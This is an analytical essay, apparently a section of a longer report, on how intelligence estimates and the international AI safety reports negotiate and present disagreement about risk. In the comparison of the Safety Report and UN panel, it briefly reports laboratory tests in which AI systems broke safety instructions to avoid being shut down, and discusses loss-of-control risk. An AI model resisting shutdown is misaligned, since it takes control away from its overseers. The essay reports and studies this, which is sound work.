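The climate record supports the argument that government approval removes findings about responsibility and policy. It gives much less support to the claim, repeated in the 2026 workshop paper on AI risk models, that government pressure made the IPCC's risk estimates too low. The sea-level omission began with the authors. An AI body that doesn't need government approval, such as the UN panel, could still leave out whatever its experts can't yet measure.

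Government approval would probably take too long for an AI body. The IPCC's three rounds of review last at least six, eight and eight weeks, for a total of at least 22 weeks. At the fastest rate the UN panel cited, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete would more than double in that time. A capability estimate could therefore become far too low between the first draft and the approved text, even if nobody made a concession.

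Secrecy would weaken the authors' main defence against government changes. IPCC authors can refuse a change by pointing to chapters that every delegate can read, and Victor published a deleted chart less than three months after Berlin. If officials delete a finding from a classified assessment, there may be no public chapter that still contains it and no archive of drafts where researchers can look for it.

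AI companies also hold much of the evidence. The 2007 report left out rapid ice flow because the published research was too thin, and AI experts who followed the same rule would leave out dangers known only from a company's internal tests. The IPCC's procedures allow unpublished material if the authors justify using it and reviewers can see it. Bommasani notes that the International AI Safety Report doesn't require its sources to be peer-reviewed. Neither rule helps if a company refuses to share its results, because the finding then never reaches a draft that governments could weaken.

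## What intelligence estimates show about agencies negotiating a judgement

American intelligence agencies have negotiated joint estimates of foreign threats since 1950. They do this in secret, but the government has declassified many of the older estimates, including footnotes in which individual agencies gave their own figures, so readers can sometimes compare the agreed text with what each agency believed and with what turned out to be true. These estimates are the closest precedent for departments jointly judging the danger from AI, because in both cases the members have budgets at stake and the people who hold much of the evidence want to hide it.

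### How agencies write an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most formal judgement on a question of national security. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts under the director of national intelligence, is responsible for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, the council first circulates terms of reference, which define the questions and assign the drafting. One or more analysts then write a draft, mostly by compiling what their agencies have already concluded. Agency representatives go through the text line by line, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, and the agency heads consider it before it goes to the president and Congress.

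The main conclusions, called key judgements, come at the front. The representatives give each one a confidence level, which describes how good the evidence is, not how probable the event is. An agency might judge with low confidence that criminals will probably shut down a hospital next year if it expects an attack but has weak evidence.

An intelligence agency can't get a sentence deleted by refusing to accept it, as delegates to the climate panel can, because the text formally belongs to the director. An agency that disagrees can print its own view in a footnote or a text box, and a CIA list of safeguards gives every member the right to dissent from any part of an estimate. In the early 1950s, representatives of three agencies sometimes argued that their shared view should go in the main text and the director's in a footnote, but the staff refused. Underdal's law shouldn't apply to this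 procedure, because it is close to chair's discretion with recorded dissent.

The drafters still bargain. Another CIA paper argues that a report full of large disagreements does policymakers "little or no good", which gives the staff a reason to reword a sentence until an objector drops a footnote. The Congressional Research Service quotes John McLaughlin, a deputy director who ran the process, as saying that negotiation waters down the judgements. Other officials valued it for bringing disagreements to the surface. Robert Gates wrote in 1987 that William Casey, even as director, had more than once approved an estimate he disagreed with and then privately told policymakers what he thought.

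Rewording can produce a sentence that means different things to the people who approved it. A 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When members of the board responsible for it compared their interpretations, one put the odds of an attack at about 80 per cent and another at about 20 per cent.

These estimates also leave out much of what a threat estimate needs, because they cover foreign developments and don't compare foreign forces with American ones. In late 1990, a less formal assessment predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely because of this prediction, and the ground fighting then ended within days. A former Senate staff member complained that nobody had told the intelligence committee about American stealth aircraft. A body assessing AI risk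 could overstate a threat in the same way if it knows what attackers can do but not how well hospitals can defend themselves.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and launched the first satellite. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an estimate that December indicated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Politicians compared such figures with American plans and warned of a "missile gap".

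The agencies had almost no direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviets were deploying, so they reasoned from what Soviet planners might want. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, their February 1960 estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. The agencies saw no sign of the crash programme needed to produce that many. They settled on 140 to 200, which they thought consistent with a force built to deter an attack or to strike first if one seemed imminent. The Army and Navy favoured the bottom of the range. The Air Force thought that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build much faster after 1961.

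By August 1960 the agencies no longer agreed on a range of figures. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (Office of the Historian), the new estimate, stated that the agencies could not positively identify any operational launch site away from the test range. It described three possible Soviet programmes and recorded which agencies believed in each. The table gives the number of launchers in each estimate. The August figures for mid-1961 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

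| Estimate | Held by | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Main text | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| September 1961 | Main text | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | 50 | 250 |

In the summer of 1961, the agencies still disagreed about how many Soviet launchers already existed. Their figures ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a paper published by the Office of the Historian. Aerial and satellite photography then gave the CIA a much better count, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* The revised estimate in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* cut the figure to between 10 and 25, and the agencies later lowered it further.

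Concessions can't explain the error in the August estimate, because it identified each agency's preferred programme and all of those programmes were too high. If the Army and Navy count as separate members, the mean of their figures for mid-1961 was about 113 across all the agencies, and the median was 100. Even the lowest figure, 50, was twice the top of the later range. A rule that let the member with the lowest figure set the estimate would have produced the most accurate one available.

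The Army had identified the mistake at the time, objecting in a footnote that the other agencies were dismissing negative evidence as insufficient and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation". In April 1960 a working group with members from the armed services, the CIA and the National Security Agency had also concluded that the test range was the only operational site. But the analysts knew that they couldn't see most of the Soviet Union, so they decided that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none. That was reasonable, but it gave them no grounds for a figure of 150.

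The agencies' interests help to explain why their figures differed, but not why they were all too high. The Air Force, which would receive much of the money spent on closing a missile gap, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy gave the lowest, but they competed with the Air Force for funds, so they also had a motive and may have been right partly by luck. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its figures were still far too high. It had consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, which shows that a large panel helps little if its members share an assumption. British intelligence had much the same raw information and made better ICBM estimates, apparently because its analysts started from different assumptions, but it then did rather badly on shorter-range missiles.

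The demand for a number made the problem worse. According to a CIA briefing note drafted in February 1961, the evidence on ICBM deployment was so poor that the analysts would have preferred to give no figures, but they thought the missile was too important to leave them out. The main text therefore gave a precise figure for something they thought they could hardly estimate, when a vaguer text would have been more accurate.

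### Team B, 1976

The agencies later made the opposite mistake. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, their projections in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. By the mid-1970s, critics believed the agencies habitually underestimated the Soviet Union, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked for a rival assessment.

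George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, approved the experiment although his top analysts opposed it. Military Wiki's *Team B* reports that 16 outside experts were divided into three panels. One studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims. All three could use the same classified information as the agencies' analysts, who became known as Team A.

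"Team B" usually refers to Pipes's panel. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists the attendees, including Paul Wolfowitz and several generals. It also records that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a former official who had long warned of Soviet power. The arms control official Paul Warnke later complained, in a passage quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, that every member had made a career of "viewing the Soviet menace with alarm".

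In its report, printed in the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), the panel accused the agencies of consistently underestimating Soviet aims. The panel also treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as a hint that the Soviets might already be using one, much as the missile analysts had treated the lack of launch sites.

The Team B report was partly right about how the agencies worked. An assessment in the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* calls the accusation "far too simplistic" but accepts that the agencies put too little effort into understanding the motives behind Soviet military policy. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) introduces extracts from the report and argues that some of the same faults still weaken American assessments.

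The historian Anne Cahn argues in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* that the panel counted Soviet soldiers, tanks and missiles but ignored their quality. The panel had access to defectors' accounts of a system in collapse. The Soviet Union collapsed 15 years later, although that doesn't settle what its leaders wanted in 1976.

If Cahn is right, Team B erred because of who was on it. Its members agreed about the Soviet Union before they met, so nobody had to make a concession. The exercise was also a poor test of the regular estimates. Team B's members, unlike Team A's, were both outsiders and hawks, and either difference could explain a gap between the teams' conclusions. To separate the two effects, Bush would have needed another outside panel, chosen by somebody who thought the agencies exaggerated the threat.

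Warnke thought that outsiders might usefully review Soviet capabilities but that an "independent" analysis of Soviet aims was bound to fail. Later tests may reveal a missile's true accuracy, but a government's aims can change or be unclear even to its own officials. A body assessing AI risk is likely to have the same difficulty judging what criminals or foreign governments will choose to do with a system, even if it measures the system's abilities well. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence subcommittee that reviewed the exercise published its report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), with separate views attached.

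### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In September 2002, while Congress was debating a war with Iraq, senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons. The agencies delivered it in about four weeks. Cold War estimates normally took six to eight weeks, and the big ones on Soviet forces could take six to eight months. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, the agencies had not made a thorough joint assessment of Iraq's weapons since December 2000.

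The estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of an active programme for any of these weapons.

Much of the nuclear case depended on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories know more about centrifuges than any other part of the government, thought they probably weren't. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy about the tubes and was the only agency to dispute that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

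The Energy Department's position is odd because it rejected the most important physical evidence but accepted the conclusion. The published estimate doesn't show whether other evidence persuaded the department, such as Iraq's efforts to rebuild its staff of weapons specialists, or whether it conceded the conclusion to avoid opposing the majority on both points.

State's dissent took up a prominent text box, and the first key judgement referred readers to it. But the government also released an unclassified white paper. *Primary Differences in the Key Judgments of the Classified National Intelligence Estimate*, another chapter of the Senate report, prints the two versions side by side. The classified version begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The white paper drops "We judge that" and the reference to State's view. It did say that some specialists thought the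 tubes were for conventional weapons, but it didn't say which agencies they worked for, so readers couldn't tell that they included the government's main experts on centrifuges.

Congress authorised the war that October. The classified estimate had recorded the State Department's dissent in a text box, as it was meant to, but the public didn't see that dissent before the war, and the majority's judgement still became the government's case for invading.

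State joined the majority on chemical and biological weapons. The agencies' agreement was weak evidence, though it looked strong, because they relied on the same few sources. For example, their claims about mobile biological laboratories came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

#### What the inquiries found

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, the Senate committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the major key judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The committee blamed poor analytical methods. James Clapper, who headed one of the agencies involved, later told senators that the cause was ineptitude, not political pressure. He had a personal stake in the matter, though his explanation reflected poorly on him.

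A presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb reported in 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq covers the claims about nuclear and biological weapons in detail. The commission found that the analysts had effectively reversed the burden of proof, because they wanted evidence that Iraq did not have weapons before they would doubt that it did. The estimate attributed gaps in the evidence to Iraqi deception, so finding nothing could not count against the theory. In a CIA statement (2003) months after the invasion, the agency's director still defended the estimate on these grounds and praised a process in which agencies could openly dissent.

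In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that analysts had tended to overreact to earlier mistakes. Western agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war and were determined not to do so again. American estimates of Soviet missiles changed in a similar way, from far too high in 1960 to too low later in the decade. Officials who have just suffered for one kind of error have a strong reason to prefer the other kind. An AI body's first public mistake could therefore affect its estimates for years.

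These findings suggest that shared assumptions were the main cause. Concessions explain at most the Energy Department's position, and nobody had chosen the agencies' staff for believing that Iraq had weapons. Even some senior Iraqi officers believed it did. A different membership might still have helped. The centrifuge experts took part, but their department was one of several, and its view of the tubes carried no extra weight in the main text.

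By 2007 the American agencies had changed how they prepared estimates. Agency heads had to submit formal assessments of the strengths and weaknesses of their sources, and each estimate had to include a box explaining the levels of confidence and terms such as "we judge". The agencies also sent drafts to outside readers.

The November 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme showed that better sourcing can't correct a poor choice of what to put first. It judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, a sharp change from the 2005 assessment. Critics such as the diplomat Dennis Ross objected less to this judgement than to its prominence. Iran was still learning to enrich uranium, which is harder than designing a warhead, and the headline drew attention away from that work.

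#### When to trust a dissent

State's dissent on Iraq and the Army's complaint about the missile estimates were both right, and policymakers largely ignored them. But the Air Force's footnotes to the same missile estimates were less accurate than the main text, so readers can't assume that dissenters are right. In August 1960, a policymaker who chose to believe the dissenters would have had to choose between forecasts of 200 and 700 launchers for mid-1963.

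The dissenters' reasons were more useful than their figures. The Army argued from the absence of launch sites, which could be checked with better photography, and was. The Air Force argued that Soviet leaders would never be content with deterrence, which couldn't be checked that way. A reader who didn't know which agency was right could still have seen that the Army's claim was easier to test and asked for the evidence.

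### The origins of COVID-19

When American intelligence agencies examined where COVID-19 came from, they published their disagreement instead of a compromise. According to the *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, released in 2021 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, all of them considered both animal-to-human infection and a laboratory accident plausible. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured the animal explanation with low confidence. One agency, later identified as the FBI, favoured the laboratory explanation with moderate confidence. Three reached no conclusion, as Daily Sabah reported.

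Two agencies have since come to favour a laboratory origin, both with low confidence. ProPublica reports that the Energy Department did so in 2023 after receiving new intelligence, and Fortune (2025) reports that the CIA did so in January 2025.

Under consensus drafting, the agencies would probably have published only the statement that both explanations were plausible. They could have repeated it in 2023 and 2025, and nobody outside would have known that two of them had changed their minds. Because the agencies' judgements were published separately with confidence levels, readers could see the shift and could tell not to make too much of it.

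Readers still lacked much of what they needed to weigh the judgements. The 2021 summary didn't name the agencies, so readers couldn't tell whether the ones with the most biologists agreed with each other. A report in 2023 left out the confidence levels. It said that Energy and the FBI had reached the same conclusion for "different reasons" without giving them. Their agreement would count for much more if they had separate evidence than if one was repeating what the other had told it.

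Simply counting agencies would also be misleading, because it would give low-confidence and moderate-confidence judgements the same weight and ignore how much each agency knows about viruses. Low confidence also does not mean low probability, so calculating a pooled estimate would require asking the agencies for numbers.

Changes in leadership make the later judgements harder to interpret. John Ratcliffe took over the CIA the same week it announced its new view. He had said in 2023 that a laboratory leak was the "only theory supported by science, intelligence, and common sense". But the CIA had carried out the review under his predecessor, so his appointment may have affected only the decision to publish. Nobody has yet established where the virus came from, so the case can show how much readers learn from a set of separate judgements, but not whether those judgements were accurate.

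### The dismissals of 2025

In the spring of 2025 the National Intelligence Council assessed whether Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had said that it was, and his administration was relying on the claim to deport alleged members. The council found no coordination between the government and the gang, according to PBS, and its memorandum became public.

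Leaked emails later suggested that the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had asked the analysts to "rethink" the assessment. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request* points out that officials can make such a request for legitimate as well as political reasons. New evidence may have arrived, for example, or the first version may have answered the wrong question.

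In May, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, each of whom had more than 25 years' experience in intelligence. A spokesperson described the move as part of an effort to end the "weaponization and politicization" of the intelligence agencies, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). Gabbard's office also told reporters that she had fired the two because they opposed the president, but gave no examples. Critics cited in Lillis's *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US* said that her wider campaign against leaks was depriving the agencies of expertise they needed.

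If the two officials had slanted their work against the president, replacing them could make later estimates more accurate. Without examples, outsiders can't check whether they did. They were removed within weeks of an unwelcome finding, which makes it reasonable to suspect that the finding was a cause but doesn't prove it.

The dismissals didn't change the memorandum, so comparing its drafts wouldn't show their effect. Any effect would come later, when analysts who had seen the dismissals decided how firmly to word the next assessment, or whether to start it. A right to dissent doesn't protect against this, because officials who fear for their jobs are unlikely to use it. The same risk would apply to the staff of the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence chairs.

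Lord Butler's review had considered a similar danger in Britain, where the Joint Intelligence Committee brings the agencies' judgements together. It recommended that the committee's chair be someone who had dealt with ministers in a very senior role and was demonstrably beyond influence, and so was probably in their last job before retirement. Such a chair would have little to gain from pleasing a minister. But the government would still choose the chair, and could pick someone who already agreed with it.

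## How the international AI reports handled disagreement

The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the International AI Safety Report and gave him the final say on its wording. His team published an interim edition in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. Since March 2026 Bengio has also co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, which released its preliminary report that July. Neither group asks governments to approve its text, so the experts decided how much of their disagreement to show readers.

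### Who settles the wording of the Safety Report

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the climate panel as the inspiration for the work, but the report has no line-by-line approval. Government nominees comment on drafts, and the chair makes the final decisions.

The UK government's 2024 rules let a nominee who still disagreed with Bengio ask for a footnote or an appendix entry. The rules applied only to the first two editions and call for a review before any later one. The government's summary of the rules, last updated in July 2025, still mentions the right to have a dissent noted.

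Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the review of the February 2026 edition but don't mention that right. Subject experts read early drafts. A fuller draft then went to the nominees, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The edition has no appendix of dissents, and neither its executive summary nor its section on capabilities by 2030 attributes a disagreement to a named nominee.

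A nominee's silence is weak evidence of agreement. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any adviser or government, so a nominee who disagrees loses little by staying quiet. A nominee who asks for a footnote has to defend it in public and may have to clear it with a ministry first. A delegate negotiating a climate report has more reason to speak up, because other governments can later quote the approved sentence to the delegate's own government.

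Governments can still influence the Safety Report through the people they nominate. Ciarán Seoighe, the deputy head of Ireland's research agency, told Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’*, 2025) that he had acted as a conduit for the country's AI experts, so one nominee's comments may represent many people's. Governments can also use forewords to state their priorities without changing the findings. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and the Indian minister used his to argue for fair access to data and computing power.

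The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated someone to the advisory panel, along with the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The list includes China but not the United States, which attended the Bletchley summit. It may be incomplete, since it begins with the word "including", and nominating someone does not imply endorsing the text.

The absence of an American nominee probably changed few sentences, because the chair had discretion over the wording and many of the writers work at American universities. If every nominee had a veto, the absence would have removed one possible objector and might have led to stronger wording. It may matter more after publication, because the UK government expects nominees to promote the findings in their own countries, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, may have nobody to do that.

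The writers don't all share one view of AI risk. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, one of the writers, argued in the first report for judging AI by its "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do. According to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, his example was a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed how a language model could help somebody make a bioweapon. Kapoor pointed out that all the information was also on Wikipedia. The writing group also included Rishi Bommasani and Lucia Velasco, who have both written in favour of building scientific consensus on AI.

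The 2024 rules gave the final decision to Bengio alone. In 2026, according to the report, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under his leadership. Bengio and colleagues don't explain who would decide if he and the lead writers disagreed, so power may not be more widely shared than before. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, also helps to run the process. Five of the 14 people listed in the secretariat work there, and the other nine work for Britain's AI Security Institute.

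### How the UN chose forty experts

The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. An open call that autumn drew 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General took account of expertise, discipline, region and gender in choosing 40 nominees, and gave "due consideration" to candidates whom governments had put forward. The Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. They serve for three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

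No country may have more than two members on the United Nations panel. The United States, China and Germany each have two, and 34 other countries have one. But members don't always work in the country they come from. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, eight of the 40 hold posts at American universities, including the members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Members' mistakes may therefore be less independent than a list of 37 countries suggests, although working at an American university doesn't make someone a spokesperson for the United States.

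The limit on nationality also does not restrict who members work for. Members include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, whereas the EU's panel excludes anyone employed by an AI provider. The UN requires its members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could cause a conflict, but Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, complained that the preliminary report contained no individual declarations. The report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues added that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

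They also thought it was unclear whether governments could filter what the panel wrote. The UN's published answers are fairly reassuring on this. The panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and it can write briefs on subjects it chooses. But the General Assembly fixed the timing of the annual report, and the secretariat is in a UN office with its own policies to promote.

### Whose disagreements readers see

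The panel had little time to debate. Its other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on", according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

Ressa's account conflicts with the disclaimer at the front of the report, which states that no member is expected to endorse every point. If Ressa was right, every finding needed nearly unanimous agreement, which gave the most reluctant member a great deal of power over the wording. The disclaimer implies that some findings stayed in even though some members disagreed with them.

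Ressa also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, because scientists from every region looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. Their agreement is less impressive than if they had worked separately, because forty people who draft together will reach the same text whether or not they started with the same opinion. Nobody has published what the members thought beforehand.

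Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of smoothing its disagreements into a "broad consensus", although the UN asked it to document disagreements as well as agreement. The charge is fair for disagreements among the panel's members, but less fair for those among other experts. On the economy, for example, the United Nations report presents rival forecasts side by side. In one, AI adds under 1 per cent to productivity over ten years. In another, full automation raises output roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply.

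The panel also explains part of the economic dispute. In a recent survey of economists and AI specialists, most of the disagreement remained even when respondents assumed the same rate of AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would adapt. A finance ministry can use that finding to decide what to study.

The passages on loss of control include nothing similar, although forecasters have published widely differing estimates of catastrophic risk. The Safety Report has the same gap to a lesser extent. Bengio and colleagues often write that experts disagree, as the 2024 rules required, and sometimes give the rival figures, but they attribute the disagreement to the field and never to their own advisers.

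An international network of government testing institutes has shown that a body can report its own disagreements. After a meeting in San Diego, the AI Security Institute published notes recording that attendees agreed on testing whole AI systems and not only the models inside them, but "did not reach consensus" on how flexible templates for test reports should be. Perhaps nobody objected to publishing this disagreement because templates are a much less sensitive subject than the loss of human control over AI.

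### The same risks in two texts

The Safety Report and the UN report appeared five months apart and cover several of the same dangers.

| Subject | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of capabilities | By 2030, anything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration is plausible | Progress has not slowed and may be accelerating |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities for it but are improving in relevant areas | The risk grows as AI agents get more freedom, and reliable ways of keeping control are lacking |
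| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more | Criminals use AI; the same abilities help attackers and defenders, and can outpace human teams |
| Biological weapons | Developers could not exclude that their models might help novices | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is unknown |

The passages on pace are compatible because the UN panel mostly described the past, while Bengio and colleagues looked ahead to 2030. The panel included measurements by METR, a research group that tests the length of tasks AI systems can complete. That length had been doubling every 6.6 months and, since October 2024, every 4.6 months.

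The panel's summary gives a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete, and the two ends of that range lead to very different projections. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems could complete tasks that take a person half an hour about 80 per cent of the time. If that length doubled every seven months for four more years, the tasks would take a person about 58 hours, or seven working days. If it doubled every four months, they would take about 2,050 hours, or a working year.

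The reports differ most clearly on loss of control, partly because they define it differently. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The UN panel writes of losing control of "one or more AI agents", which could include a much smaller accident. The panel also cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A system could do that in a test and still lack the skills to escape control in the real world.

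The UN text is more alarming but in one respect less informative. The panel writes that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. That was also true of much weaker systems, and it will stay true until somebody finds such a guarantee, however likely a disaster is. Researchers can test the Safety Report's estimate that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, and could find it wrong. That estimate will also go out of date faster, because it rests on evidence published before December 2025.

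New evidence explains most of the difference on cyberattacks. The UN panel could describe April 2026, when AI developers and large technology and finance companies began using unreleased models to look for flaws in common software. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Bengio and colleagues had finished two months earlier, so they had to rely on older results, such as a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the flaws in real software.

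Neither text gives the probability of a successful attack on, say, a hospital, so neither contains a complete threat estimate.

The Safety Report and the UN panel's report are both vaguest about biological weapons. The Safety Report's main evidence is that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help novices develop such weapons. That could mean that a model was dangerous or that its tests were poor. The Safety Report adds that it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hold people back. The UN panel lists the whole subject among the questions on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions.

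This resembles the "cannot be ruled out" that negotiators choose when they can't agree on a number. Here, though, the evidence may be too thin to support a firmer statement. Few people can lawfully test whether a novice could make a weapon with AI's help, and without such tests it is hard to answer Kapoor's question about what AI adds beyond what a library offers.

### From a plateau to rapid acceleration

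Bengio and colleagues write that plausible paths for AI through 2030 range "from incremental or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration", and that experts have little consensus on which is most likely. Four scenarios by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describe possible paths within that range.

In the first scenario, progress stalls and AI in 2030 still needs a lot of human help with longer tasks. In the second, progress slows and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, it continues at the recent rate, and AI can do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, it accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at most or all kinds of mental work. Each scenario comes with a historical comparison, such as the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

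A sceptic and an enthusiast could both sign up to the four scenarios while disagreeing about how likely each one is. Suppose the sceptic gives them probabilities of 40, 40, 15 and 5 per cent, and the enthusiast gives them 5, 15, 40 and 40. The sceptic sees a 20 per cent chance that progress continues at its recent rate or speeds up, and the enthusiast sees an 80 per cent chance. A minister deciding whether to retrain civil servants would want to know about this disagreement, but the four scenarios alone don't show it.

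But the range is an accurate report of uncertainty if the writers had no agreed probabilities. In that case, a single forecast would have been falsely precise, like the missile figures that American analysts would have preferred not to give in 1961. Bengio defended giving a range at the UN launch. He told reporters that governments need decisions that work under any plausible scenario, and that he was agnostic about how soon AI might greatly speed up its own development.

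He was less even-handed about the low end of the range. He said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau but "there is no evidence for that", though companies' progress could stall the following month. The Safety Report therefore includes a plateau as something that might happen later. This is reasonable, but readers could easily assume that the four scenarios are equally well supported.

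Bengio and colleagues did give probabilities for one part of the range. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Similar estimates for all four scenarios would have given the minister much more information while still conveying the uncertainty.

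The range therefore loses information even if nobody made a concession. Nothing in the published procedure suggests that a government bargained for the plateau. Finding out whether the writers held back a firmer judgement would require asking each of them separately for the four probabilities they would have given in 2025.

### Two reports with one chair

A minister who finds the same warning in both reports may count it as two independent findings, but several people besides Bengio had roles in both efforts. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was on the Safety Report's first advisory panel, according to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*.

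The two bodies also share ideas and evidence. Both organise their advice around an "evidence dilemma", meaning that governments which wait for proof may act too late. Both rely on METR's measurements of task length, so if METR's method overstates progress, the error affects both reports. Both also cite a test in which AI agents beat human researchers at two-hour engineering tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. If the two reports' errors had a correlation of 0.6, which is only a guess, the reports would be equivalent to 1.25 independent ones under the formula for panels with shared errors.

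Bengio led both teams, so his own opinions can't easily explain why one text has a reassuring sentence about current systems and the other doesn't. The other members, the different rules or the evidence from early 2026 must explain most of the difference. He may also have had less control at the UN, where he shares the chair and has no published right to settle the wording.

### Too little alarm or too much

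Tucker and colleagues also make a contrasting complaint, that the UN panel gave too much prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophe, and much thinner treatment to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They write that these emphases mirror the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Without questioning anyone's integrity, they object that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether a subject is prominent because it matters most or because of who sat on the panel.

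The report's layout doesn't support the charge very well. Its central chapter has eight findings, and only the one on AI agents deals mainly with loss of control and cyberattacks. Others cover the concentration of the industry, neglected languages, false information and children's rights. The panel also describes how machine translation fails speakers of Tigrinya, in one case translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

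The co-chairs gave catastrophe more weight when they spoke for themselves than in the agreed text. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science can't guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. Ressa said the risks to societies, security and "our species" were too high. The agreed text warns that the gap between capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Journalists who listened to the launch would have got a stronger impression of the danger than people who read the seven chapters on separate subjects.

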